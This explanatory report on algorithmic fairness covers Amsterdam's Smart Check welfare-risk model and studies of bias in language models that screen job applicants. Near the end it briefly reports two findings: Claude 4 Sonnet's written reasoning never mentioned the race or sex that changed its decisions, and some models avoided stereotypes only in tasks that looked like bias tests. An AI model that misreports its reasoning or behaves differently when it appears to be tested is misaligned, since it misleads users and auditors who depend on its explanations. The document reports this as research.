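For the health algorithm, the test could compare how well the score predicts high illness with how well it predicts high spending. A model trained on cost might well fail. But the developer would first have to name spending as the outcome to avoid, which is unlikely if it chose cost as a good measure of need.

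## Amsterdam's welfare check: correcting a model and testing it in the field

Diagnoses were available for everyone the health-care algorithm had scored. A welfare office usually has no comparable data, because it learns whether an application contains a serious error only if somebody investigates. The City of Amsterdam faced this problem when it built Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications for closer review.

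The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a national childcare benefits scandal broke. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned in 2021. *How to be fair?* (2024) notes that the model in that case rated people without Dutch nationality as higher risk.

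Amsterdam wanted to avoid a repeat. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping applicants out of debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city estimated that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

### How Smart Check scored an application

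The model used 15 features. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in the Algorithm Register, lists data on housing, assets, income and earlier benefits. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature. In its basic form,

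$$\log\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{15}(x_{15}),$$

where each $f_j$ is a curve that training fits to one feature. An official can look up how much an applicant's assets, for example, raised or lowered the score.

Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. There, one employee checked whether the case deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and an employee of another department made the final decision. No applicant was therefore rejected on the score alone, but investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, and the investigation could delay payment.

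The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the people in these records had the label "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

Researchers call this situation the selective labels problem. The caseworkers' choices determine whose outcomes enter the data, so the records contain no outcome for anyone the caseworkers waved through. A model trained on such data estimates

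$$P(\text{worthy} \mid x, \text{investigated}) = P(\text{worthy} \mid x) \times \frac{P(\text{investigated} \mid x, \text{worthy})}{P(\text{investigated} \mid x)}.$$

The city wanted the first factor on the right, which is the chance that an application with features $x$ deserves investigation. The fraction depends on how caseworkers choose, and if they choose differently for different groups, the model learns that difference too.

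### The first model's errors

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the first model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, gives the model's results by nationality. The last two rows of the table below are calculated from the others.

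| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Implied base rate | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| Implied share of worthy cases found | 59.2% | 44.4% |

The model wrongly flagged 17.68% of non-Dutch applicants. These were 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants who didn't deserve investigation, so $17.68 / 43.88 = 40.3\%$ of all non-Dutch applicants didn't deserve it. The base rate, the share who did, was therefore 59.7%. The same calculation gives a base rate of 47.0% for Dutch applicants.

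The model was much more likely to flag an innocent non-Dutch applicant than an innocent Dutch one. The gap was larger by region of origin, with applicants of a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those of a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. But when the model flagged a Dutch applicant, it was wrong more often than when it flagged a non-Dutch one. In the same month, the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) warned that bias often comes from models that use sensitive information such as age or gender, but Smart Check used neither and was still biased.

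The four percentages published for the non-Dutch group are precise enough to show that it contained at least 345 people. If it contained exactly 345, then 139 were innocent, and the model flagged 183 people, including 61 of the innocent ones. At that size, the non-Dutch false discovery rate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the 6-point gap in that rate could be chance. The 18-point gap in false positive rates is probably too large to be chance.

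The implied base rates are far above the 7% of recipients whom caseworkers flagged, so they can't describe applicants in general, and the difference between them may not exist in that wider group either. Suppose that 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch people apply, and that 50 in each group have made a serious error. Caseworkers send 30 of those 50 to investigators in each group, along with 34 innocent Dutch applicants and 20 innocent non-Dutch ones. The records then show that 30 of 64 Dutch cases (47%) and 30 of 50 non-Dutch cases (60%) deserved investigation. A model trained on these records would rate non-Dutch applicants as riskier, although both groups made errors equally often and caseworkers sent more innocent Dutch applicants to investigators.

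This explanation fits what the city found when it ran the same bias test on its caseworkers. They wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more often than men, the reverse of the model's pattern in both cases. It is also possible that investigators judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly once a case was open, which would be label bias, or that non-Dutch applicants really made more errors, perhaps because the forms are in Dutch. Finding out would require investigating a random sample of applications, but at an error rate of 3%, a sample of 1,000 would reveal only about 30 errors and put 970 innocent people under investigation.

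### Why the error rates can't all be equal

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows how the measures depend on one another. Let $p$ be a group's base rate and TPR the share of worthy cases that the model finds. Wrong flags make up $(1-p) \times \text{FPR}$ of the group, and right ones $p \times \text{TPR}$. The ratio of wrong to right flags is also $\text{FDR}/(1-\text{FDR})$. Setting the two ratios equal and rearranging gives

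$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{FDR}}{1-\text{FDR}} \times \text{TPR}.$$

Suppose that Amsterdam had a model with a false discovery rate of one third in both groups that found 60% of the worthy cases in both. Its false positive rate would have to be $1.48 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 44\%$ for non-Dutch applicants and $0.89 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 27\%$ for Dutch applicants. The difference in base rates alone causes this gap, and no adjustment to the model can close it while the other two measures stay equal.

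Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica had shown that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Because the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, a tool that met the developer's standard had to have unequal error rates of the kind ProPublica found.

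Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores instead of yes-or-no flags. They consider three conditions:

- Among people in each group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30% have the outcome (calibration within groups).
- People without the outcome have the same average score in each group.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in each group.

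A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Similarly, a method that comes very close to meeting all three must predict almost perfectly, or the groups must have almost equal base rates. This holds whether a computer or a person assigns the scores.

Lighthouse Reports goes further. Its audit describes fairness as a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing bias on one measure is mathematically guaranteed to increase it on another. The theorems rule out exact equality on all the measures at once, but a model can still improve on all of them. Suppose a more accurate model found 80% of the worthy cases in both groups, with false positive rates of 20% for non-Dutch and 16% for Dutch applicants.

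| Gap between groups, in percentage points | First model | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 9.7 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of worthy cases found | 14.8 | 0 |

Every gap is smaller, even though the base rates are the same. The trade-off is much harder to avoid if the model gets no better at telling worthy cases from innocent ones. If the city had simply flagged more Dutch applicants until their false positive rate and the share of worthy cases found matched the non-Dutch figures, their false discovery rate would have risen to 45%, and the gap in that measure would have doubled to 12 points.

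Amsterdam chose to measure the people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in their group, which is not one of the measures in the theorems. It wanted this share to be equal across groups so that each carried the same burden of needless investigations. The share was 17.68% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% for Dutch applicants, a ratio of about 1.3. The city rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure reflected the model's efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups.

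Its choice had a practical advantage. Calculating the share of each group wrongly flagged requires outcomes only for the people the model flags, plus a count of all applicants, so selective labels distort this share less than they distort the false positive rate. But even when the share is equal across groups, innocent people in one group can face a higher risk of being flagged. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the false positive rate would be $15/40.3 = 37\%$ for non-Dutch applicants and $15/53.0 = 28\%$ for Dutch ones.

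The city's measure can be compatible with equal false discovery rates. A model that flagged 40% of each group and was wrong about 35% of those flags would wrongly flag 14% of each group. It would find a smaller share of the cases that deserved investigation among non-Dutch applicants than among Dutch applicants, which some people would consider unfair to the Dutch.

### Reweighting the records

To narrow the gap, the city's data scientists reweighted the training data, the same correction as in the earlier example of the firm's promotions. The standard formula comes from the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders. A record from group $s$ with label $y$ gets the weight

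$$w(s, y) = \frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s, y)},$$

the share of such records that one would expect if group and label were unrelated, divided by their actual share. Here is how it works on an invented set of 3,400 investigations.

| Group and label | Records | Expected if unrelated | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worthy | 600 | 500 | 0.83 | 500 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 400 | 500 | 1.25 | 500 |
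| Western, worthy | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1.09 | 1,200 |
| Western, not worthy | 1,300 | 1,200 | 0.92 | 1,200 |

Before weighting, 60% of the non-Western cases and 46% of the Western cases are worthy. After weighting, both figures are 50%. Amsterdam's weights moved in the same directions for all four kinds of record.

On the test data, the correction made the share of people wrongly flagged almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny. The city wrote in the Algorithm Register that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

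After reweighting, the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially, and men's disadvantage didn't change. Full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting increased the difference. A weight applies to the whole record, so it also changes what the model learns about assets, housing and everything else in it. The city had tried to correct only the gaps by nationality, and a spokesperson later said that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

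Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighting might help migrants overall and still leave some of them, such as migrant women, worse off. Suppose the 1,000 non-Western cases in the table consist of 500 men, 400 of them worthy, and 500 women, 200 of them worthy. The weights above bring the share of worthy cases to 50% for the whole group, but to 73% for the men and 31% for the women. The gap between the sexes grows slightly, from 40 to 42 percentage points. The city could have added weights for each combination of nationality, sex, parenthood and so on, but with 3,400 records, many combinations would soon have had too few cases to estimate the weights.

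### The live pilot

In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications over about three months. The Algorithm Register dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August.

The gaps had now reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged. Smart Check was meant to reduce investigations but increased them, and they were about as likely to find something as with caseworkers.

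Even this last comparison may be indirect. In the Pulitzer Center's account, a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model. But Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. If that is right, the model's results are being compared with caseworkers' earlier results on other applicants.

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the city council in late November 2023 that the pilot was over. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end of the whole project in autumn 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, although its own staff did much of the work, and the cost of that work is hard to estimate.

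### Why the gaps reversed

The increase in investigations is easier to explain. More than half the cases in the training data deserved investigation, so the model's scores and threshold suited a population in which errors were common. Suppose that half of the training cases deserved investigation but only 7% of the pilot's applicants did, and that the features within each group were otherwise unchanged. With even starting odds, a score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1 that a case deserves investigation. With starting odds of 0.075 to 1, the same evidence gives odds of only 0.096 to 1, a chance of 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

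The real drop in performance was evidently smaller, since flags in the pilot were correct about as often as caseworkers' referrals. The true error rate may have been above 7%, because that figure counts only the people caseworkers flagged, not everyone who had made an error. Still, Lighthouse Reports also found that the ratio of false positives to false negatives was far higher in the pilot than before, and concluded that the threshold was too low. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but it isn't clear that it would have evened out the differences between groups.

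Chance may account for part of the reversal. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 16% of all applicants, roughly the first model's rate, a 22% difference would mean about 141 women and 115 men were wrongly flagged. Even if the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in 12. Lighthouse Reports looked at eight demographic characteristics, and if these were independent, there would be about an even chance of seeing at least one such gap. They aren't independent, and the model may have wrongly flagged many more people, which would make chance a less likely explanation, but the 22% figure is still imprecise.

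The same caution applies to the apparent success before the pilot. The city kept the reweighted model because the gap by nationality had almost vanished in its test data. Some of that balance was probably luck and couldn't be expected to recur with new applicants.

The applicants had also changed, because the training data described people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious, whereas the pilot scored everyone who applied. In the earlier example, caseworkers' looser standard for Dutch applicants made non-Dutch applicants look riskier among the cases investigated, although both groups had the same error rate. Reweighting removes that kind of difference, but it can't show how the 15 features relate to errors among people who never attracted suspicion. For them, the relationship may differ between men and women or between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

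Finally, the labels recorded caseworkers' judgements. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model would learn those mistakes as facts. Reweighting changes how much each judgement counts but doesn't correct it, so whether it brings a model closer to the truth depends on what was wrong with the data. The city had some warning of this from a study comparing methods for making algorithms fairer, which a researcher named Goedhart completed at the City of Amsterdam in October 2020. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, reports Goedhart's conclusions that such methods don't always work as promised and that the trade-off between fairness and predictive power depends mainly on the quality of the initial data.

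Lighthouse Reports considers the deterioration difficult to attribute, and the published evidence doesn't establish its cause. Scoring the pilot's applications with both versions of the model would help identify it. If the original version also flagged too many Dutch applicants, the change in applicants would be the likelier cause. If it still flagged too many non-Dutch applicants, the correction probably went too far. The city would still lack outcomes for most people flagged only by the original version, unless someone investigated them too.

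The audit's own figures are also somewhat uncertain. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their code to officials, who ran it and returned totals. The city couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its own bias report. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation and considers the results substantively the same.

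### The client council, the city and its caseworkers

The strongest opposition came from people the model would have scored. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its comments persuaded the city to use fewer variables and drop age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that the model affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A page by Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, later listed the project as an example of citizen participation and called the council's input valuable, without mentioning that the council had wanted the experiment stopped.

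Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but he thought the council would never have agreed because its members were too afraid of another scandal. He accepted that the city couldn't say for certain that the model didn't discriminate. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser and former fraud investigator, had hoped for fewer needless investigations, since more than half of those into new applications found no wrongdoing. He now says the city won't use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

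De Zwart thinks better testing would not have helped, because he objects to using past behaviour to judge what citizens will do. He suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. A false positive would then lead to an unnecessary letter rather than a home visit. Amnesty International also objects to risk profiling, and in June 2026 it called for a ban on governments' use of such algorithms and asked public bodies to stop using them in the meantime (van Trigt, 2026). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that has reviewed systems for government ministries, would allow their use on welfare recipients under strict conditions and without protected characteristics.

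Surveys suggest that the council's distrust is common among recipients elsewhere. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) summarises research with more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between a slower human decision and a faster one by AI with more wrongful rejections. Recipients were more reluctant to accept the AI than other people, who overestimated recipients' trust in it even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. (The summary also says that Smart Check disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, which runs together the results of two versions of the model.)

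When the pilot ended, Amsterdam returned to relying on its caseworkers, whose process the city's own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, considers this a decision in itself, because the objections to the model also apply to the people it would have replaced. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why an algorithm should have to meet a higher standard than caseworkers do, and notes that nobody systematically tried to correct their bias. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agrees that the existing system discriminates and adds that the council had always said so. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

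Caseworkers can also be biased in the direction most people would expect. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports on an internal analysis at the UWV, the national benefits agency, which found that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. A city that trained a model on records like those would start with a different bias from Amsterdam's, so weights that worked in one office could worsen the bias in the other.

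## Language models that screen job applicants

Amsterdam trained Smart Check on its own past investigations, but a chatbot that an employer uses to assess applications has learned mostly from websites and books rather than hiring records. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) note in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

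### How a model learns to link people with jobs

A large language model learns by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text. Training minimises the average penalty

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gave to the word $w_t$ that actually came next. As with the Austrian score, the best predictions match the proportions in the data. If "The nurse finished" continues with "her shift" in 90 of 100 comparable sentences, the model learns to give "her shift" a 90% chance. Word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers, also picked up such associations. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, recall a 2016 finding that one such system encoded "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker".

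Text is a less accurate record of the labour market than Austria's social insurance data. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) measured how GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, placed 3,495 occupations and social roles on scales from female to male and from young to old. The two scales had a correlation of 0.87, so the roles it placed closer to male also tended to be closer to old, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women.

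In one experiment, GPT-4o mini wrote 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, with only the applicant's name changed. It made applicants with women's names 1.6 years younger on average than those with men's names and gave them 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. When the model scored the résumés from 1 to 100, older applicants scored higher, and age raised men's scores more than women's. But a year of age added only about 0.04 points, so being 1.6 years younger would lower a woman's score by less than a tenth of a point, and young women scored higher than young men.

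Most chatbots also go through preference training. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings (rewards) without moving too far from its original behaviour. In the standard form of this method, the ideal result for two possible answers $a$ and $b$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi(b\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(b\mid x)} \times e^{\,(r(x,a)-r(x,b))/\beta}.$$

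Here $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities before and after training, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose a model is three times as likely to call a group "aggressive" as "friendly". If raters strongly dislike "aggressive", the last factor might be 1/30, which makes "friendly" ten times as likely. If the two answers have equal rewards, perhaps because no rater saw a prompt of that kind, the original odds of three to one remain. Real models generalise, so the correction can also reach prompts similar to those used in training.

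### The paired-résumé test

Researchers test whether a group signal changes a decision by submitting two applications that are identical except for that signal, usually the name. Economists developed the method to study human employers. In a well-known 2004 experiment, applications with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. In a later experiment with more than 83,000 applications, the gap in callback rates was 2.1 percentage points.

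Two studies from 2024 applied the method to language models. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that turn documents into lists of numbers and rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. According to the University of Washington, the models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over White men's. These percentages measure how often the models favoured a group, not by how much. Glazko and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, found that GPT-4 ranked a résumé with disability-related awards lower than the same résumé without them.

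The next large study found a different pattern. It began with *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) and grew to about 361,000 résumés and five models. The researchers report in VoxDev's *AI in hiring* that the models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications, with differences of about 1% to 2%.

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real American job postings, created four pairs of applicants for each, and asked every model to answer yes or no to a phone interview. If $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the White applicant got a yes, $c$ the number in which only the Black applicant did, and $n$ the number of pairs, then

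$$\text{gap} = 100 \times \frac{b-c}{n}.$$

For GPT-3.5 Turbo this is $100 \times (953-443)/24{,}024 = 2.12$ percentage points in favour of White names, almost the same as the gap among human employers. The table shows the gaps for five of the models. A gap is positive if the model favoured White or male names and negative if it favoured Black or female names.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
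| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Gaps of less than half a point in the table could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. GPT-5.4 mini therefore had no clear gap on either measure. No model released after 2023 clearly favoured White or male names.

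Many decisions can differ between groups even when the overall gap is small. Llama 3.1 8B had a race gap of 3 points in favour of Black names, but it treated the two applicants differently in 15% of pairs (3,643). It favoured the Black applicant in about 2,180 of these and the White applicant in about 1,460. Some of these decisions might have changed with a different name from the same group, which the study did not test.

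Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a similar instability in nearly a million résumé summaries by four models. The facts in the summaries hardly changed with the applicant's name. The sentence assessing the applicant's fit for the job sometimes did, but without consistently favouring any group. An auditor who compares group averages would miss this, but an applicant could lose an interview because of their name.

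### Why the studies disagree

Gao and colleagues suggest that newer preference training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found a slight preference for women and non-White candidates, which is consistent with overcorrection. They too suspect that the later stages of training are the cause.

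However, the comparison between generations rests on a single model from 2023, which had already been through preference training. If training explains the reversal, its content or amount must have changed. Model generation also can't explain why researchers disagree about the same model. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two studies of one version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening, and the other found none.

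The prompt has a large effect even when the model stays the same. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used 111 real résumés from information technology and told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero. When the researchers added Meta's name, location and description of its culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash interviewed Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones. Asking for written reasoning first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For that condition, they replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with an older version because it rejected nearly everyone.)

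Meta's description praises diversity, which might seem to explain the direction. But when the researchers deleted those phrases, the gap stayed about the same.

A model family can apparently favour women for one decision and men for another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in versions for men and women from six ethnic groups. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The men's versions also contained words such as "decisive", and the women's contained words such as "empathetic", so in a follow-up with 300 résumés the researchers varied these words separately from the name, title and pronouns. When the models acted as ordinary recruiters, a man's name, title and pronouns alone raised DeepSeek's estimate by 1.5%. A later DeepSeek model favoured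 women when Gao and colleagues asked it about interviews.

For GPT-4o mini, the name, title and pronouns made no clear difference, but the male-coded words raised its estimate by 1.0%. Studies that change only the name would miss that effect.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that the way a text signals race matters, because it held the models and the question constant. The study tested 19 models, including GPT-5, on whether they judged people in short texts to be hireable. All 19 rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by 3 percentage points on average. When the text was in African American English instead, all 19 rated its writer as less hireable than the writer of the same text in standard English, by 31 points on average.

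Models may respond differently when the prompt states a candidate's sex or race outright. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested six small open models this way. Women received lower recommendation scores when a job advertisement used words like "competitive", and non-White candidates received lower scores when it asked for things like "seamless cultural fit". By removing parts of the prompt, the researchers found that the stated sex or race was the main cause. eWeek reports on another study in which mid-sized open models chose between equally qualified men and women for 332,044 real Indian job advertisements. Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs.

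Newer models seem less likely to favour White or male names in a simple yes-or-no test, but that test is too narrow to show that they are fair. The direction of the bias depends on the prompt, the decision and, above all, how the application signals race or gender. An employer would have to test its own model with its own prompt, on the decision it actually makes.

### Dialect and hidden stereotypes

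Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, showed how a model can express no open prejudice and still judge people by stereotypes. They gave 12 versions of five language models texts in African American English and standard American English, including 2,019 tweets with translations, and never mentioned race. For each pair of texts $t_a$ and $t_s$ with the same meaning, they compared the probability that the model would describe the writer with an adjective $x$, such as "intelligent" or "lazy". Averaged over all the pairs, the association is

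$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x\mid t_a^{\,i})}{P(x\mid t_s^{\,i})}.$$

A positive value means that the model links the adjective more with African American English. The stereotypes were more negative than any that researchers had recorded in Americans since 1933. The models also matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models chose to convict 69% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62% when it was in standard English. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce these stereotypes as strongly, so a general bias against non-standard writing can't fully explain the result.

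When asked directly about African Americans, the newer models gave positive answers. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no preference training, with GPT-3.5, which had. On a scale from −2 to 2, the rating of the adjectives in direct answers rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while the rating of the hidden ones stayed at about −1.1. The researchers believe that preference data contain few examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. If so, the reward in the earlier formula would not change the original odds.

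GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also differ in other ways, but a more controlled study supports the same conclusion. For *Aligning to What?* (2025), researchers trained their own models with several methods and datasets and found no meaningful effect on hidden bias. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) found that preference training made hidden associations worse in Llama 3, while agreement with openly racist statements fell almost to zero.

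Hidden dialect prejudice persists in newer models. Törnberg ran the tests between January and March 2026, and the 31-point gap in hireability was statistically clear in 14 of the 19 models. The test used only 15 pairs of short introductions. Törnberg wrote them with many dialect features, so the gap would probably be smaller for an ordinary application. Few people write a résumé in dialect, so the risk is greater when a system reads chat interviews or social media posts.

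The newest models in these studies date from spring 2026. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku avoided stereotypes in tasks that looked like bias tests but not in others. Reasoning before answering may help some models. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it greatly reduced hidden associations in GPT and Claude models but made no clear difference in Gemini or Llama.

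### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Source | Improvement | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Karvonen and Marks | Gaps near zero with a simple prompt | Gaps of 6 to 9 points with a company description |
| Removing names | Karvonen and Marks | The model can't react to a name | Colleges still reveal race |
| Preference training | Hofmann and colleagues | Open stereotypes much more positive | No clear change in hidden ones |
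| Editing internal representations | Karvonen and Marks | All gaps below 2.5 points | Up to 3.7 points lost on a knowledge test |

Instructions are easy to give, and Glazko and colleagues reduced disability bias by giving principles of inclusion to a customised version of GPT-4. But an instruction that works in one prompt may fail in another. When Keita and colleagues told models to act as a senior expert with fairness training instead of an ordinary recruiter, the gap between men and women narrowed in three models and widened in two.

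Removing names has the same weakness as deleting the sex column in Austria, because other details can still reveal an applicant's group. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college alumni network. Some résumés listed Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others listed Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured graduates of the Black colleges. An employer could delete colleges as well, but it would lose information about education, and the applicant's wording could still reveal their sex.

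In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026) used preference training to target hidden bias directly, teaching models to give matching answers for the two dialects. This narrowed the average gap when the models judged one text at a time, but not reliably when they saw both together. That is a serious limitation for hiring, where applicants compete for the same job.

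Internal editing was the most effective repair in these tests. As a language model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about each group and took the difference, after scaling, as a direction $u$ that stands for race or sex. They then changed every activation $v$ to

$$v' = v - \big(\langle v,u\rangle - m\big)\,u,$$

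where $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along that direction and $m$ is the midpoint between the two groups. If White names average 4 on this scale and Black names 2, every activation moves to 3 and keeps everything unrelated to the direction. In Mistral Small, adding the company details had raised the race gap from 2 points to 11, and the edit brought it close to zero. The model's score on a standard knowledge test fell by only 0.1 points, while Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7. The edit also reduced the gaps caused by colleges, although the researchers had found the direction using other texts.

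The method requires access to a model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed model can't use it. It also removes only the distinctions somebody has chosen, in this case Black or White and male or female. *Aligned but Blind* attributes Llama 3's hidden stereotypes to a failure to represent race internally, which is another reason for caution. Karvonen and Marks measured interview decisions, so their results don't show how the edit affects hidden stereotypes.

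Human review doesn't reliably correct a biased model. In another University of Washington study, 528 people showed little bias when choosing candidates on their own, but when a simulated AI made biased recommendations, their choices mirrored its bias. Reading the model's explanation may not help either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and its written reasoning never mentioned these characteristics.

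### Applicants with unusual careers

All these repairs depend on knowing which group to protect. Suppose an applicant spent two years having cancer treatment and her résumé shows only a gap between two jobs. Removing her name or neutralising race and sex inside the model would not change how it treats the gap.

Researchers have studied how language models treat parental leave and general career breaks more than how they treat breaks caused by illness. NYU Tandon's *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* (2023) warned that models could screen out qualified candidates because of maternity-related gaps. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether candidates with employment gaps perform as well as others, and all ten leaned towards yes. The results on dialect are a reason not to rely on such answers, since a model's stated view may not match how it rates a résumé. *BiasLab* also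 notes that no published study has established whether candidates with gaps do perform as well.

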